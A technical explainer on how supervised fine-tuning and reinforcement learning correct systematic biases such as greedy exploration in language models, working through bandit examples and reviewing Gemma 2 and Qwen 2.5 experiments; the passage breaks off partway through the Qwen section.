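# Correcting systematic biases in language models with reinforcement learning on outcomes and reward models

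## How demonstrations and rewards change a model's behaviour

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far, and writes by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities. Developers first pre-train the model on a large amount of text, which gives it a general command of language. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine the probabilities) until it answers questions, follows instructions or acts in some environment roughly as they want. Models still make mistakes after both stages, and some of these mistakes are systematic, meaning that they tend to go in the same direction. A model may settle too early on an option that has worked, agree with a user who is wrong, claim more confidence than its accuracy warrants, or write more than the question needs.

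The usual way to correct a bias is more fine-tuning, which takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model will produce demonstrations, which are example responses from a person, an algorithm or another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning scores the model's own responses and raises the probability of those that scored above average. RL is attractive because it needs only a score for the result, so nobody has to write out the correct behaviour. Whether either method corrects a given bias depends on how it changes the model's probabilities, which one can work out by hand for a small enough case.

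The base model is the model before the fine-tuning being discussed, whatever training it has already had. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses or actions, given a prompt. A rollout is one response, or one whole episode of play, that the model generates during training.

### Bias and random error

A systematic bias is a repeated error in one direction, measured against a stated standard such as the true answer or the best available action. Random error has no preferred direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make the separation exact with a decomposition from statistics:

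error = bias² + variance

Statisticians normally apply the bias-variance decomposition to a method that they retrain many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead put the same question repeatedly to one fixed, trained model and look at the spread of its answers. Bias then measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model always errs in the same way and 1 when all its error comes from variance.

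Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, of which A is correct. We can write the model's answer as a 1 for the option it picks and a 0 for each of the others, write the correct answer the same way, and measure the error as the squared distance between them. A model that picks B every time has an error of 2, all of it bias. A model that picks A in 40% of samples and B, C and D in 20% each has an expected error of 1.2, of which 0.48 is bias and 0.72 is variance. A majority vote over many samples would give A for the second model but still give B for the first. Averaging over samples can therefore often remove the effect of variance, but a systematic bias calls for a change to the model itself.

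The decomposition applies to one question at a time, but a bias such as overconfidence spans many questions. A model that reliably misdates one battle and misspells one surname has two consistent but unrelated errors. An overconfident model errs in the same direction across thousands of unrelated questions, which gives a training method a common pattern to correct. Bias also exists only relative to a target, as Hägele and colleagues note. The target is clear for a sum but much less clear for the length of an answer, so people can disagree about whether there is a bias at all.

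### The multi-armed bandit

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting in which the standard is beyond dispute. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, each with its own arm and unknown payout rate. In each of T rounds, the player pulls one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) point out in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that this is easier than RL in general because feedback is immediate, so the player need not plan through a long chain of changing situations. The player must still balance exploitation, pulling the arm that looks best, against exploration, pulling others to find out whether they are better.

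Regret measures how well a player handles that conflict. It is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time:

Regret(T) = Σ over arms of (gap of the arm) × (number of times the player pulled it)

where an arm's gap is the difference between the best arm's average payoff and its own. A player who spends 50 rounds on an arm that pays 0.5, while another would have paid 1.0, has a regret of 25.

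Under the greedy rule, a player pulls whichever arm has the highest average reward so far. Suppose two arms give average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, with some noise, and the better one happens to give 0.3 on its first pull while the other gives 0.5. The player moves to the worse arm and stays there for as long as its average remains above 0.3. The better arm's average stays at 0.3 because the player has stopped pulling it. Over many games, this produces a systematic bias, in the sense just defined, towards arms that have already given good rewards. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "greediness" for the same fault in a language model, which favours the best of the few actions it has tried and doesn't try the rest.

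One crude remedy is the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random arm with a small probability ε and the leading arm otherwise. It never gets stuck, but it also never stops paying for random pulls, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) does better by exploring only where there is still something to learn. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

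Q(a) + C·sqrt(log t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the average payoff of arm a so far, N(a) the number of times the player has pulled it, t the current round and C a constant that sets how much uncertainty is worth. An untried arm has an infinite bonus, so UCB begins by trying everything once.

Over a short game, UCB with a small exploration constant C is hard to tell from the greedy rule, as a bandit prompt printed in *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. After 20 pulls across five arms, one arm has averaged 1.015 over seven pulls, and another has returned −0.249 on its only pull. With C = 0.5, their scores are about 1.34 and 0.62. The first arm's score is the highest of all five, so UCB picks it, as the greedy rule would. With C = 2, the scores are 2.32 and 3.21, and UCB goes back to the second arm despite its one bad result.

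The bonus contains a square root because the average of N noisy payoffs typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) choose a bonus just large enough that an arm's score almost certainly lies above its true mean. An arm can then have the highest score either because it is good or because the player knows little about it. In the second case, pulling it shrinks the bonus and shows how good the arm is. They prove that UCB drops an inferior arm after a number of pulls on the order of log T divided by the square of its gap from the best arm, so an arm with half the gap takes about four times as many pulls to rule out. Total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas a greedy player stuck on the wrong arm keeps losing the same amount every round.

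An experimenter can have a language model play a bandit game by describing the game and the results so far in a prompt and asking for the next arm. The model usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before naming its choice. Bandits are useful for studying how to correct biases because the experimenter knows the best arm and can compute the error exactly. UCB can also generate demonstrations automatically, and the payoffs can serve as a reward, so the same game can support both kinds of fine-tuning.

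### The two training objectives

SFT minimises the cross-entropy loss on its demonstrations. In the notation of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, slightly simplified, the loss for a prompt x and a demonstrated response y is

L_SFT = −Σ over positions t of log P(y_t | x and the tokens of y before t)

Each token of the demonstration contributes one term to the loss, which falls as the model gives that token a higher probability. All the information about quality comes from the choice of demonstrations, because the loss does not measure how good a response is.

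RL fine-tuning maximises a different quantity:

J = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r(x, y)] is the expected reward of the responses y that the model generates. The second term is the KL penalty, which is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own responses, where π is the current policy and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before RL began. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from the reference, and β sets its strength.

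SFT and RL both find the direction in which changing the parameters makes a given text more probable, then multiply it by a weight. SFT uses text from outside the model, always with a weight of 1. To increase the reward term of J, RL samples a response y from the model and uses the reward minus a baseline, (r − b), as the weight, which can be large, small or negative.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is an RL method that gets its baseline from the rollouts themselves. For each prompt it samples a group of G responses, scores them and computes the advantage of response i as

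A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a group has eight responses, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If two are correct, each of those has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage rises to +2.65 and the others get −0.38, so a correct response counts for more when it is rare. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. It divides each token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling, and ignores the gain from pushing that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1.

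In RL on outcomes, the score depends on the final result and every token in a response receives the same advantage. A mistaken step in a chain of thought that ends in the right answer therefore becomes more likely, along with the sound steps around it. SFT on a well-made demonstration gives guidance at every token, but only for that one way of solving the problem.

### Where the reward comes from

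Some tasks allow an outcome reward, a score that a program can compute from the final result, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct or whether the chosen arm in a bandit task yields a reward. This score takes little compute and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but it can be noisy, because a poor arm sometimes yields a high reward and a wrong chain of thought sometimes reaches the right answer.

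Many qualities have no such check. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether an explanation is helpful, so developers ask people, or another model, which of two responses they prefer, and fit a reward model to the judgements. The usual link between judgements and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

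When two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a judge prefers either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded comparisons. This sum depends only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. The fitted score reflects what the judges chose, whatever their reasons, so if they tended to pick longer answers, longer answers get higher rewards.

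How much of such a tendency ends up in the policy depends on β. Chen and colleagues, in the chapter of their monograph on human feedback, give the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective for a given reward:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If π_opt denotes the policy on the right-hand side, the objective J for a single prompt can be written as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So J is at its maximum when π = π_opt.

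The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward/β). Suppose judges choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, and the reference model writes the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes the longer answer 60% of the time, matching the judges. At β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and it writes the longer answer 98% of the time. RL can therefore turn a mild preference among judges into a strong systematic bias that the reference model did not have, even when the optimiser works correctly.

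By the same formula, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, and a response with a very small probability becomes common only if its reward advantage is large or β is small.

### One example of both updates

An example with three arms shows how differently the two methods treat a rare but better action. Each arm has a number called a logit, and the policy chooses among the arms using a softmax, so an arm's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all three. The policy usually chooses an arm with a reward of 0.5, sometimes chooses a poor arm with a reward of 0.2, and almost never chooses the best arm, which has a reward of 1.0. There is no noise and, at first, no KL penalty.

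*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient of the expected reward on each logit as p·(r − mean reward), where p is the arm's probability and r is its payoff. For three arms with probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 and payoffs 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, the mean reward is 0.4708. In SFT, a demonstration gives the demonstrated arm's logit a gradient of 1 − p and every other logit a gradient of −p.

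| Arm | Probability | Payoff | Expected RL gradient | Gradient from one demonstration of the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.5 | +0.026 | −0.90 |
| Poor | 0.099 | 0.2 | −0.027 | −0.099 |
| Best | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.0005 | +0.999 |

The best arm has by far the largest advantage over the mean, 0.53 against 0.03 for the familiar arm. But each advantage is multiplied by the arm's probability, so the familiar arm's logit grows about fifty times as fast. Because probabilities depend on the differences between logits, one RL step of size 1 lowers the best arm's probability from 0.001 to about 0.00098 and raises the familiar arm's from 0.90 to 0.905. The expected reward rises because the policy has moved away from the poor arm, but the bias towards the familiar arm also grows.

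Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and attribute it to the poor arm. The familiar arm has a lower reward than the best arm, but its advantage is positive because the poor arm lowers the mean reward below 0.5. Without the poor arm, the mean would be slightly above 0.5 and the familiar arm's logit would fall. They also cite a condition for escape that Mei and colleagues derived in 2020 for three arms. Near such a corner, the best arm's logit gains on the familiar arm's only if the best arm is sufficiently probable relative to the poor arm. With these rewards, the ratio of their probabilities must be at least about 0.3, but it is about 0.01.

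In theory, the trap is not permanent. Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the best arm. With their step size, the remaining shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²·t), where c is the lowest probability the best arm has during training. If the best arm starts at a probability of 0.001, that bound is more than a million divided by t. For three arms that start out equally probable, they prove a bound of 45 divided by t. These are upper limits, so actual convergence may be faster, but it does depend on the starting point. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) reports the same sensitivity when the method uses sampled actions. More aggressive updates are not a safe fix, because a method that commits too fast to the actions it happens to sample can, with positive probability, never sample the others again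 (*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, 2021).

Restoring the KL penalty changes which policy training converges to, as well as how fast it gets there. By the closed-form solution, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still picks the familiar arm 85% of the time and the best arm only 14%. The best arm overtakes the familiar one only when β falls below about 0.074, and at β = 0.05 the policy picks it 96% of the time. So RL can reach its optimum exactly and still leave most of the bias in place if the penalty for moving away from the reference model is too large.

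SFT works even when the demonstrated action is rare. One demonstration of the best arm gives its logit a gradient of 0.999, about 1,900 times the expected RL gradient, and this gradient is larger for less probable actions. A single step of size 1 raises the best arm's probability roughly sixfold, to 0.006. The same step also roughly doubles the poor arm's probability, from 0.099 to 0.196, because it lowers every other arm's logit in proportion to that arm's probability, so the familiar arm's logit falls much more than the poor arm's. Further demonstrations of the best arm would correct this, but SFT doesn't use the payoffs. A demonstration of the poor arm would have raised that arm's logit in the same way, with a gradient of 0.901.

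In a real language model, an action takes many tokens to write, and the same parameters produce all the logits, so a change meant for one prompt affects others. Training on one game may therefore improve or worsen behaviour in another. The two requirements that follow from the arithmetic still apply.

RL can reinforce a better behaviour only if it appears in the model's own samples. When GRPO samples groups of eight from the three arms, about 43% of groups contain only the familiar arm, so the rewards are equal and nothing changes. About 56% mix the familiar arm with the poor one, and these groups strengthen the familiar arm. Only 0.8% contain the best arm. When the best arm appears once alongside seven pulls of the familiar arm, GRPO gives its logit a gradient of about 0.33, a third of what a demonstration would give. The main limitation is therefore how rarely the best arm is sampled. A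 developer can draw more samples, add randomness to the choices during training or lower β, but a behaviour that never occurs earns no reward, which is why there is a dispute over whether reward training can add anything that the base model lacked.

SFT needs examples of the better behaviour. In a bandit game, UCB can supply them, but the model also learns to copy whatever UCB does badly at the chosen value of C. Other biases have no ready-made source of examples. To demonstrate well-calibrated confidence, for example, a person would have to know how often this particular model is right about each kind of question. Someone who writes "I am fairly sure" into an example response is usually reporting their own confidence.

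## Greedy choices in bandit games: Gemma 2 trained on its own reasoning

Researchers had already found that language models explore poorly in bandit games before anyone used RL to correct the fault. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on these games by prompting them, without any training. In the main game, each of five buttons paid either 1 or 0. The best button paid 1 with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. A game usually lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt, how it presented past results, and whether the model reasoned before choosing.

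They looked for suffix failures, which are games in which the model never chooses the best arm again after some early round. Playing longer cannot fix such a failure. In half of its games with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best arm after the midpoint. The same happened in 48% of games for the greedy rule and 2% for UCB. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of each arm's average and number of pulls, and an instruction to reason first. Replacing the table with a raw list of results raised the failure rate in 200-round games from 3% to 12%.

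Only some of these failures were strictly greedy. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 chose the arm with the highest average reward in only about half of the rounds, although it often stayed with one arm for a long stretch. When the prompt supplied the averages but didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4 chose that arm 99% of the time. So a model can stop exploring because it follows the best average or because it repeats its own choices, and counting missed arms doesn't distinguish the two.

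*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger set of text-based games called BanditBench and tested two remedies that rely on UCB. One puts each arm's average and uncertainty bonus into the prompt, so that the model only has to add and compare them. The other is SFT on games UCB played. After SFT, the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to UCB in contextual bandits, where the best action depends on a description given in each round.

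Schmied and colleagues took their games from BanditBench and tried RL instead. Their study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026. It uses instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). In most of the games, the arms are coloured buttons and a game lasts 50 steps. Each button's mean payoff comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 3. Before any training, Schmied and colleagues measured three separate faults in the models.

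### Greediness

The measure for greediness is action coverage, the share of the available arms that the player has tried at least once:

coverage(t) = (number of different arms tried by step t) / (number of arms)

In games with ten arms, the 2B model tried an average of 40% of the arms over 64 games, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only about 25%. Coverage stopped rising after about ten steps. It stayed flat even when Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 steps, so the models were not just exploring slowly. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models levelled off in the same way. With 20 arms, no Qwen 2.5 model tried more than 35% of them and no Llama 3 model more than 65%.

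The size of the bias also depends on how the prompt presents the game, even when the payoffs follow the same rules. When the arms were numbered instead of shown as coloured buttons, the 27B model's coverage of ten arms was almost 90%.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure of good play. It counts an arm as explored after one pull, but at the middle noise level the noise in a single payoff varies as much as the arms' true means do, so one pull reveals little about an arm's mean. Full coverage can also increase total regret. With these payoffs, trying every arm once adds about 15 units of regret on average with ten arms and about 37 with 20. A player with 20 arms and 50 steps has little time to make up for that. The 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB in the 20-arm games, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short horizon. The ten-arm games are therefore better evidence that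 the models explore too little.

### Frequency bias

A model may also choose an arm just because it appears often in the prompt. To isolate this frequency bias, Schmied and colleagues generated short histories of random pulls and repeated the last pull up to 100 times. They recorded the model's probability for each of the ten arms and classed its choices as frequent (the arm that appeared most often), greedy (the arm with the best reward so far) or other. An arm that was both frequent and greedy counted as greedy, so a choice was classed as frequent only if another arm in the same history had a better reward.

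The 2B model chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time and became more certain of this choice as the repetitions increased. The 27B model had largely lost this bias, choosing the most frequent arm only 14% of the time, but it was still biased toward the greedy arm, which it chose most of the time.

Schmied and colleagues explain frequency bias differently in the two versions of their study. In the preprint, they call it an artefact of supervised pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, which often repeats itself. In the published version, they say only that it may be such an artefact or may come from insufficient capability. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, since the 27B model also learned by predicting text but showed little of the bias.

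### The knowing-doing gap

The remaining fault is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27B model to write down the UCB algorithm, calculate the value of every button and act on the result. They tested only this model because the smaller ones struggled with the calculation. It could use up to 2,048 tokens per step. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button it gave the highest value also had the highest true UCB value, even if its calculated values were inexact.

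About nine in ten of its calculations passed. In 58% of all decisions, however, the model calculated correctly and then chose greedily, taking the best of the buttons it had already tried. In only about 22% did it calculate correctly and choose the button that UCB would have chosen. The preprint and the published version also say that 64% of actions after a correct rationale were greedy. Both figures come from the same data. The 58% is a share of all decisions, and dividing it by the 90% of decisions with correct calculations gives 64%. (The published text puts the share of correct calculations at 87% in one place and 89% in another, while its detailed breakdown adds up to 90%.)

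By this definition, a choice can be greedy only while some button is untried. Once the model has tried them all, the best tried button is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. Counting the greedy choices that followed wrong calculations, at least 65% of decisions were therefore made when UCB would have tried a new button.

One game printed in the study shows where the reasoning goes wrong. The model had chosen blue four times and green seven times. It gave blue a value of about 1.17, green about 1.47 and the untried buttons infinity. It then contradicted its own list by concluding that green had the highest value, and chose green in line with that conclusion. A model can pass the test of "knowing" at such a step by writing infinity beside an untried button, so passing is weak evidence that it knows which button is best. Schmied and colleagues also tried prompts stating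 that a button with an infinite value is always preferable, but got similar results.

### Training on the model's own choices

The training uses the game's payoffs as its reward. At each step, the model receives the rules, instructions for formatting its answer, and the recent choices and payoffs. It then writes a chain of thought and a choice of arm, using up to 256 tokens in total. It samples these tokens from its own probabilities during training, but always takes the most probable token during evaluation.

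A program then takes the last choice in the text that is in the required format. If there is none, the program pulls a random arm and the model receives a penalty of −5. Schmied and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that this penalty does not outweigh them. Penalties between −1 and −10 worked in early trials, but −100 made training unstable. The models soon learned to give valid answers, so the penalty mattered mainly at the start of training.

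Each round of data collection uses 16 games from a pool of 512 and produces 800 decisions. The evaluation uses games from outside the pool, so a model cannot do well by memorising which colour gives high rewards.

Training then requires a way to assign credit to each decision. GRPO does this by comparing several responses to the same prompt, but a 50-step game would require several responses at every step, and some environments cannot return to an earlier state. Schmied and colleagues instead add up the payoffs from the current step to the end of the game (the reward-to-go) and subtract a baseline.

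This choice matters for exploration. Suppose a model has been getting 0.5 per step and, with 30 steps left, tries a new button that gives 1.0 on average. If it stays with the new button, it gets about 30 over the rest of the game instead of 15, and the decision to explore gets credit for the whole gain. If the new button is worse, the model can go back after losing a little on one step. The rewards therefore favor exploring early, but they are noisy. With a noise level of 1, the sum of 30 rewards has a standard deviation of about 5.5 from noise alone. A new button that was better by 0.1 per step would add only 3, which would be hard to detect in a single game.

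The update uses this difference as the weight for every token of the decision, including the reasoning. It clips probability ratios as GRPO does, to between 0.8 and 1.2, and includes a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Schmied and colleagues ran 30,000 updates with batches of 128 on the 2B and 9B models. They also tried LoRA, which uses less computing power by training only a small set of added parameters, on the 9B and 27B models, but it did not improve the models' decisions enough.

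### What changed after training

RL lowered the regret of the 2B model with 5, 10 and 20 arms and brought it closer to the larger models and to UCB. The results for the 9B model are less clear, because the main text of the published version says RL lowered its regret too, but the appendix says the untrained 9B model did better in the same comparison. Schmied and colleagues suggest there that the trained model explored more and could not recover the lost reward within 50 steps. This is plausible, but they did not run a longer game to check it.

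The separate measurements show how far each bias moved.

| Measurement | Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten arms tried | 2B | 40% | about 52% |
| Choices of the most frequent arm, 0–10 repetitions | 2B | 70% | 35% |
| Choices of the most frequent arm, all histories | 2B | 96% | 67% |
| Greedy actions after a correct UCB calculation | 27B | 64% | no measurement |

After 10,000 updates, the 2B model tried fewer arms than before training, so someone who had stopped training then would have concluded that RL makes greediness worse. Coverage rose above its starting point only later. Self-trapping, as in the earlier three-arm example, could explain the dip, but Schmied and colleagues do not test this explanation.

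Frequency bias fell most when the history contained few repetitions. With up to ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent arm halved, and the share that were neither frequent nor greedy rose from 8% to 35%. This implies that the greedy share also rose, from about 22% to 30%. With many repetitions, the 2B model still mostly copied the most frequent arm. RL may have had little chance to correct this, because a 50-step game cannot repeat an arm 100 times.

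In the abstract, Schmied and colleagues also say that RL narrows the knowing-doing gap. However, they measured that gap only in the untrained 27B model, and the models they trained were the ones that had struggled with the calculation. Lower regret is compatible with a narrower gap, but it could also come from better habits unrelated to calculating UCB values.

RL did better in a contextual bandit in which the model recommends films. The untrained models barely matched random choice, while the trained 2B model performed about as well as a version of UCB designed for such tasks. However, the prompt describes each user and includes a numerical summary of their tastes, so a model can improve by learning to use this description. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the model learned to explore.

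### Rewarding exploration directly

Even after RL, the 2B model left nearly half of the ten arms untried. Schmied and colleagues then tested several ways to make it explore more. The most effective was to have a program pull each arm once before the model starts choosing. In the preprint, they report that this nearly closed the gap between the untrained 27B model and UCB. The models could evidently choose well among arms once they had a result for each, so their main weakness was collecting those results.

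With an exploration bonus, the model received an extra reward of 1 whenever it pulled an arm for the first time in a game. This raised coverage to 70%, from 50% with ordinary RL, and lowered regret further towards that of UCB. A bonus of 1 is large in this game, where the arms' mean payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. Trying a new arm is therefore usually rewarded immediately, and the model no longer has to connect an early pull with payoffs many steps later.

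The bonus makes this a different kind of correction from training on payoffs, which reward whatever works, because it rewards a behaviour that the designer already knows is missing. It also disappears after one pull, so unlike UCB's bonus, it gives the model no reason to return to an arm that had one unlucky result. In a short game with many arms, it could even encourage a model to explore too much.

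Random exploration helped less. Schmied and colleagues replaced the model's choice with a random arm 10% of the time and found only minor benefits. They had trouble finding a rate that raised coverage without also raising regret. The model had not written any reasoning for random or forced pulls, so when RL used these pulls, the researchers added a stock sentence saying that the arm was untried and worth exploring. Those versions of RL therefore included a small amount of demonstration.

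### Reasoning and Tic-tac-toe

Chain-of-thought reasoning mattered as much as RL training. In the ten-arm game, the 2B model trained with RL but without reasoning barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. Schmied and colleagues treat reasoning as a source of exploration, since different chains of thought lead to different choices and so give RL a wider range of choices to select from.

Performance also depended on how long the model could reason. With a limit of 16 or 64 tokens, the model learned to write short rationales that did not help it choose. Doubling the usual limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. However, at around 500 tokens per step, a single game can require 25,000 tokens, and generating them can take up most of the training time.

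The same method also improved play at Tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the board the model sees next. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that moves at random, the 2B model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. This return is the share of games won minus the share lost, so 0.75 could mean 75% wins and 25% draws, or 87.5% wins and 12.5% losses. Schmied and colleagues describe the 0.15 as winning 15% of games, which would be true only if the model never lost. Against a strong search algorithm, the average return rose from −0.95 to 0, the score for a draw.

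The trained model's performance depended heavily on the prompt listing the legal moves. Without that list, its return against the random player was only 0.45. The Tic-tac-toe results show that RL made the model a better player, but they do not separate greediness or any other bias from ordinary mistakes.

### Learning from UCB instead

Schmied and colleagues also ran SFT on 32,000 bandit games played by UCB, a total of 1.6 million decisions. They made two versions of the data, one with only UCB's choices and one with a written calculation added to each choice. The calculation gave the count, average and UCB value of every button, followed by a sentence explaining the decision. SFT on either version brought regret close to UCB's own, which ordinary RL did not achieve in these games.

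SFT without reasoning is the more informative case because it taught a model to reproduce UCB's choices directly, whereas RL had done badly without a chain of thought. The paper reports this SFT result beside the RL results for the 2B model. If both used the same network, the 2B model could play much better than it did after RL, even without working through the numbers in writing. RL would then have fallen short because it did not find that behaviour from the payoffs, at least within 30,000 updates.

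This is expected given the information each method receives. A UCB demonstration shows the model exactly when to try a new arm, whereas a payoff shows only how one arm did on one pull, so the model has to infer the value of exploring from many noisy games. Copying the teacher is the more efficient way to remove greediness when a near-optimal teacher exists and the test games resemble the training games.

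The student model also learns the particular settings of the UCB algorithm that it imitates. In the two demonstrations printed by Schmied and colleagues, the uncertainty bonus is sqrt(1/N), without the log t term that makes a button's bonus grow while it goes unpressed. In one of them, blue has returned −1.91 on its only press and has a UCB value of −0.91, while red has the highest value, 1.71. If the rest of the data used the same formula, blue's value would stay at −0.91 until it was pressed again, and UCB would press it again only if every other button's value fell below that. The model learns from the demonstrations to try every button once, but after that it may learn to be rather greedy.

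The comparison is also open to a practical objection, because anyone who can generate UCB demonstrations can run UCB itself, which needs no language model and very little computation. A language model is more useful for decisions that no standard algorithm covers, where 32,000 near-optimal examples would be harder to produce. RL can still be used for those decisions if the results can be scored, so its modest gains on bandits may be a better guide to such tasks than the success of SFT, which depended on UCB demonstrations. Schmied and colleagues expect RL to hold up better than SFT when the number of arms or the payoffs change, but they leave that test to future work.

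### Limits and newer models

The evidence that RL corrects greediness comes from a narrow set of experiments. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 also showed the bias in tests, but Schmied and colleagues trained only Gemma 2 models with RL, and only the smallest of these clearly improved. The games were limited to 50 steps. Good exploration lowers reward at first and raises it later, so it gains less over 50 steps than it would in a longer game, and RL reinforces it less.

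Newer models do better in at least some simple games. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B on three-armed games. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. When the arms had meaningless random labels and the payoffs had no noise, Gemini scored 0.15, the same as UCB, and Qwen3 scored 0.15 or 0.16. OLMo scored between 0.29 and 0.47, depending on the story in the prompt.

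These games were much easier than the ones Gemma 2 played. One pull of each arm was enough to identify the best one. The prompt also gave the average payoffs, the kind of help GPT-4 had needed in 2024. Good results in these games therefore do not show that the models would explore well with ten arms and noisy payoffs.

Meaningful labels brought back large errors even in the easy games. Austin and colleagues labelled the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and gave "Highest" to the worst arm. Regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90 for Qwen3 and between 0.79 and 1.00 for OLMo, which chose the worst arm every time in the clothing version of the game. Gemini's regret was lower, between 0.17 and 0.27, but it reached 0.56 in the clothing game when the arms had misleading product names. If a label suggests that one arm is good, a model may treat a decent first payoff from that arm as confirmation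 and never try the others.

Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more after negative rewards than after positive ones, even when the differences between the arms were the same. UCB would behave identically in both cases, because adding a constant to every payoff does not change which arm has the highest score. In Gemma 2's games, about half the buttons had a negative mean payoff. If Gemma 2 also explores more after negative payoffs, its coverage would probably have been even lower in a game where every payoff was positive.

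## Lower regret with less exploration: Qwen 2.5 trained by demonstrations and by three rewards

For Gemma 2, SFT on UCB's games worked better than RL on payoffs, but SFT differed from RL both in using a near-optimal teacher and in having the model copy instead of trying things out. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., preprint September 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) separates these factors by adding an RL reward for choosing the arm that UCB would choose. It also checks whether models with lower regret explore better.

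Chen and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). They trained one set of models on Gaussian games and another on Bernoulli games, all with five arms and 50 rounds. In the Gaussian games, the arms' mean payoffs came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull added noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the Bernoulli games, each arm returned 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise returned 0.

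The prompt listed how often the model had pulled each arm and the arm's average payoff. Gemma 2 got a list of recent results instead.

For SFT, Chen and colleagues took about 32,000 decisions from games played by UCB with C = 0.5, roughly a fiftieth of the number in Gemma 2's SFT data. Each demonstration calculated the UCB value of every arm, compared the values and named the arm with the highest.

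### Three rewards for the same game

The RL runs use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict future reward and uses that prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses a group average. Each update uses 3,200 decisions from 64 new games. The runs have no KL penalty because Chen and colleagues found it unnecessary when there is no learned reward model.

In one version the reward is the raw payoff. As with Gemma 2, this reward is noisy, and the benefit of exploring comes late. When one arm is better than another by 0.5 on average, a single pull of the better arm still yields less than a single pull of the worse one 36% of the time. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) argues that an agent trained only to maximise reward can still learn to explore if its tasks have recurring structure, it has a memory, and training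 can assign credit over long periods. Bandit games with a record of past pulls meet the first two conditions, so credit assignment is the likely obstacle.

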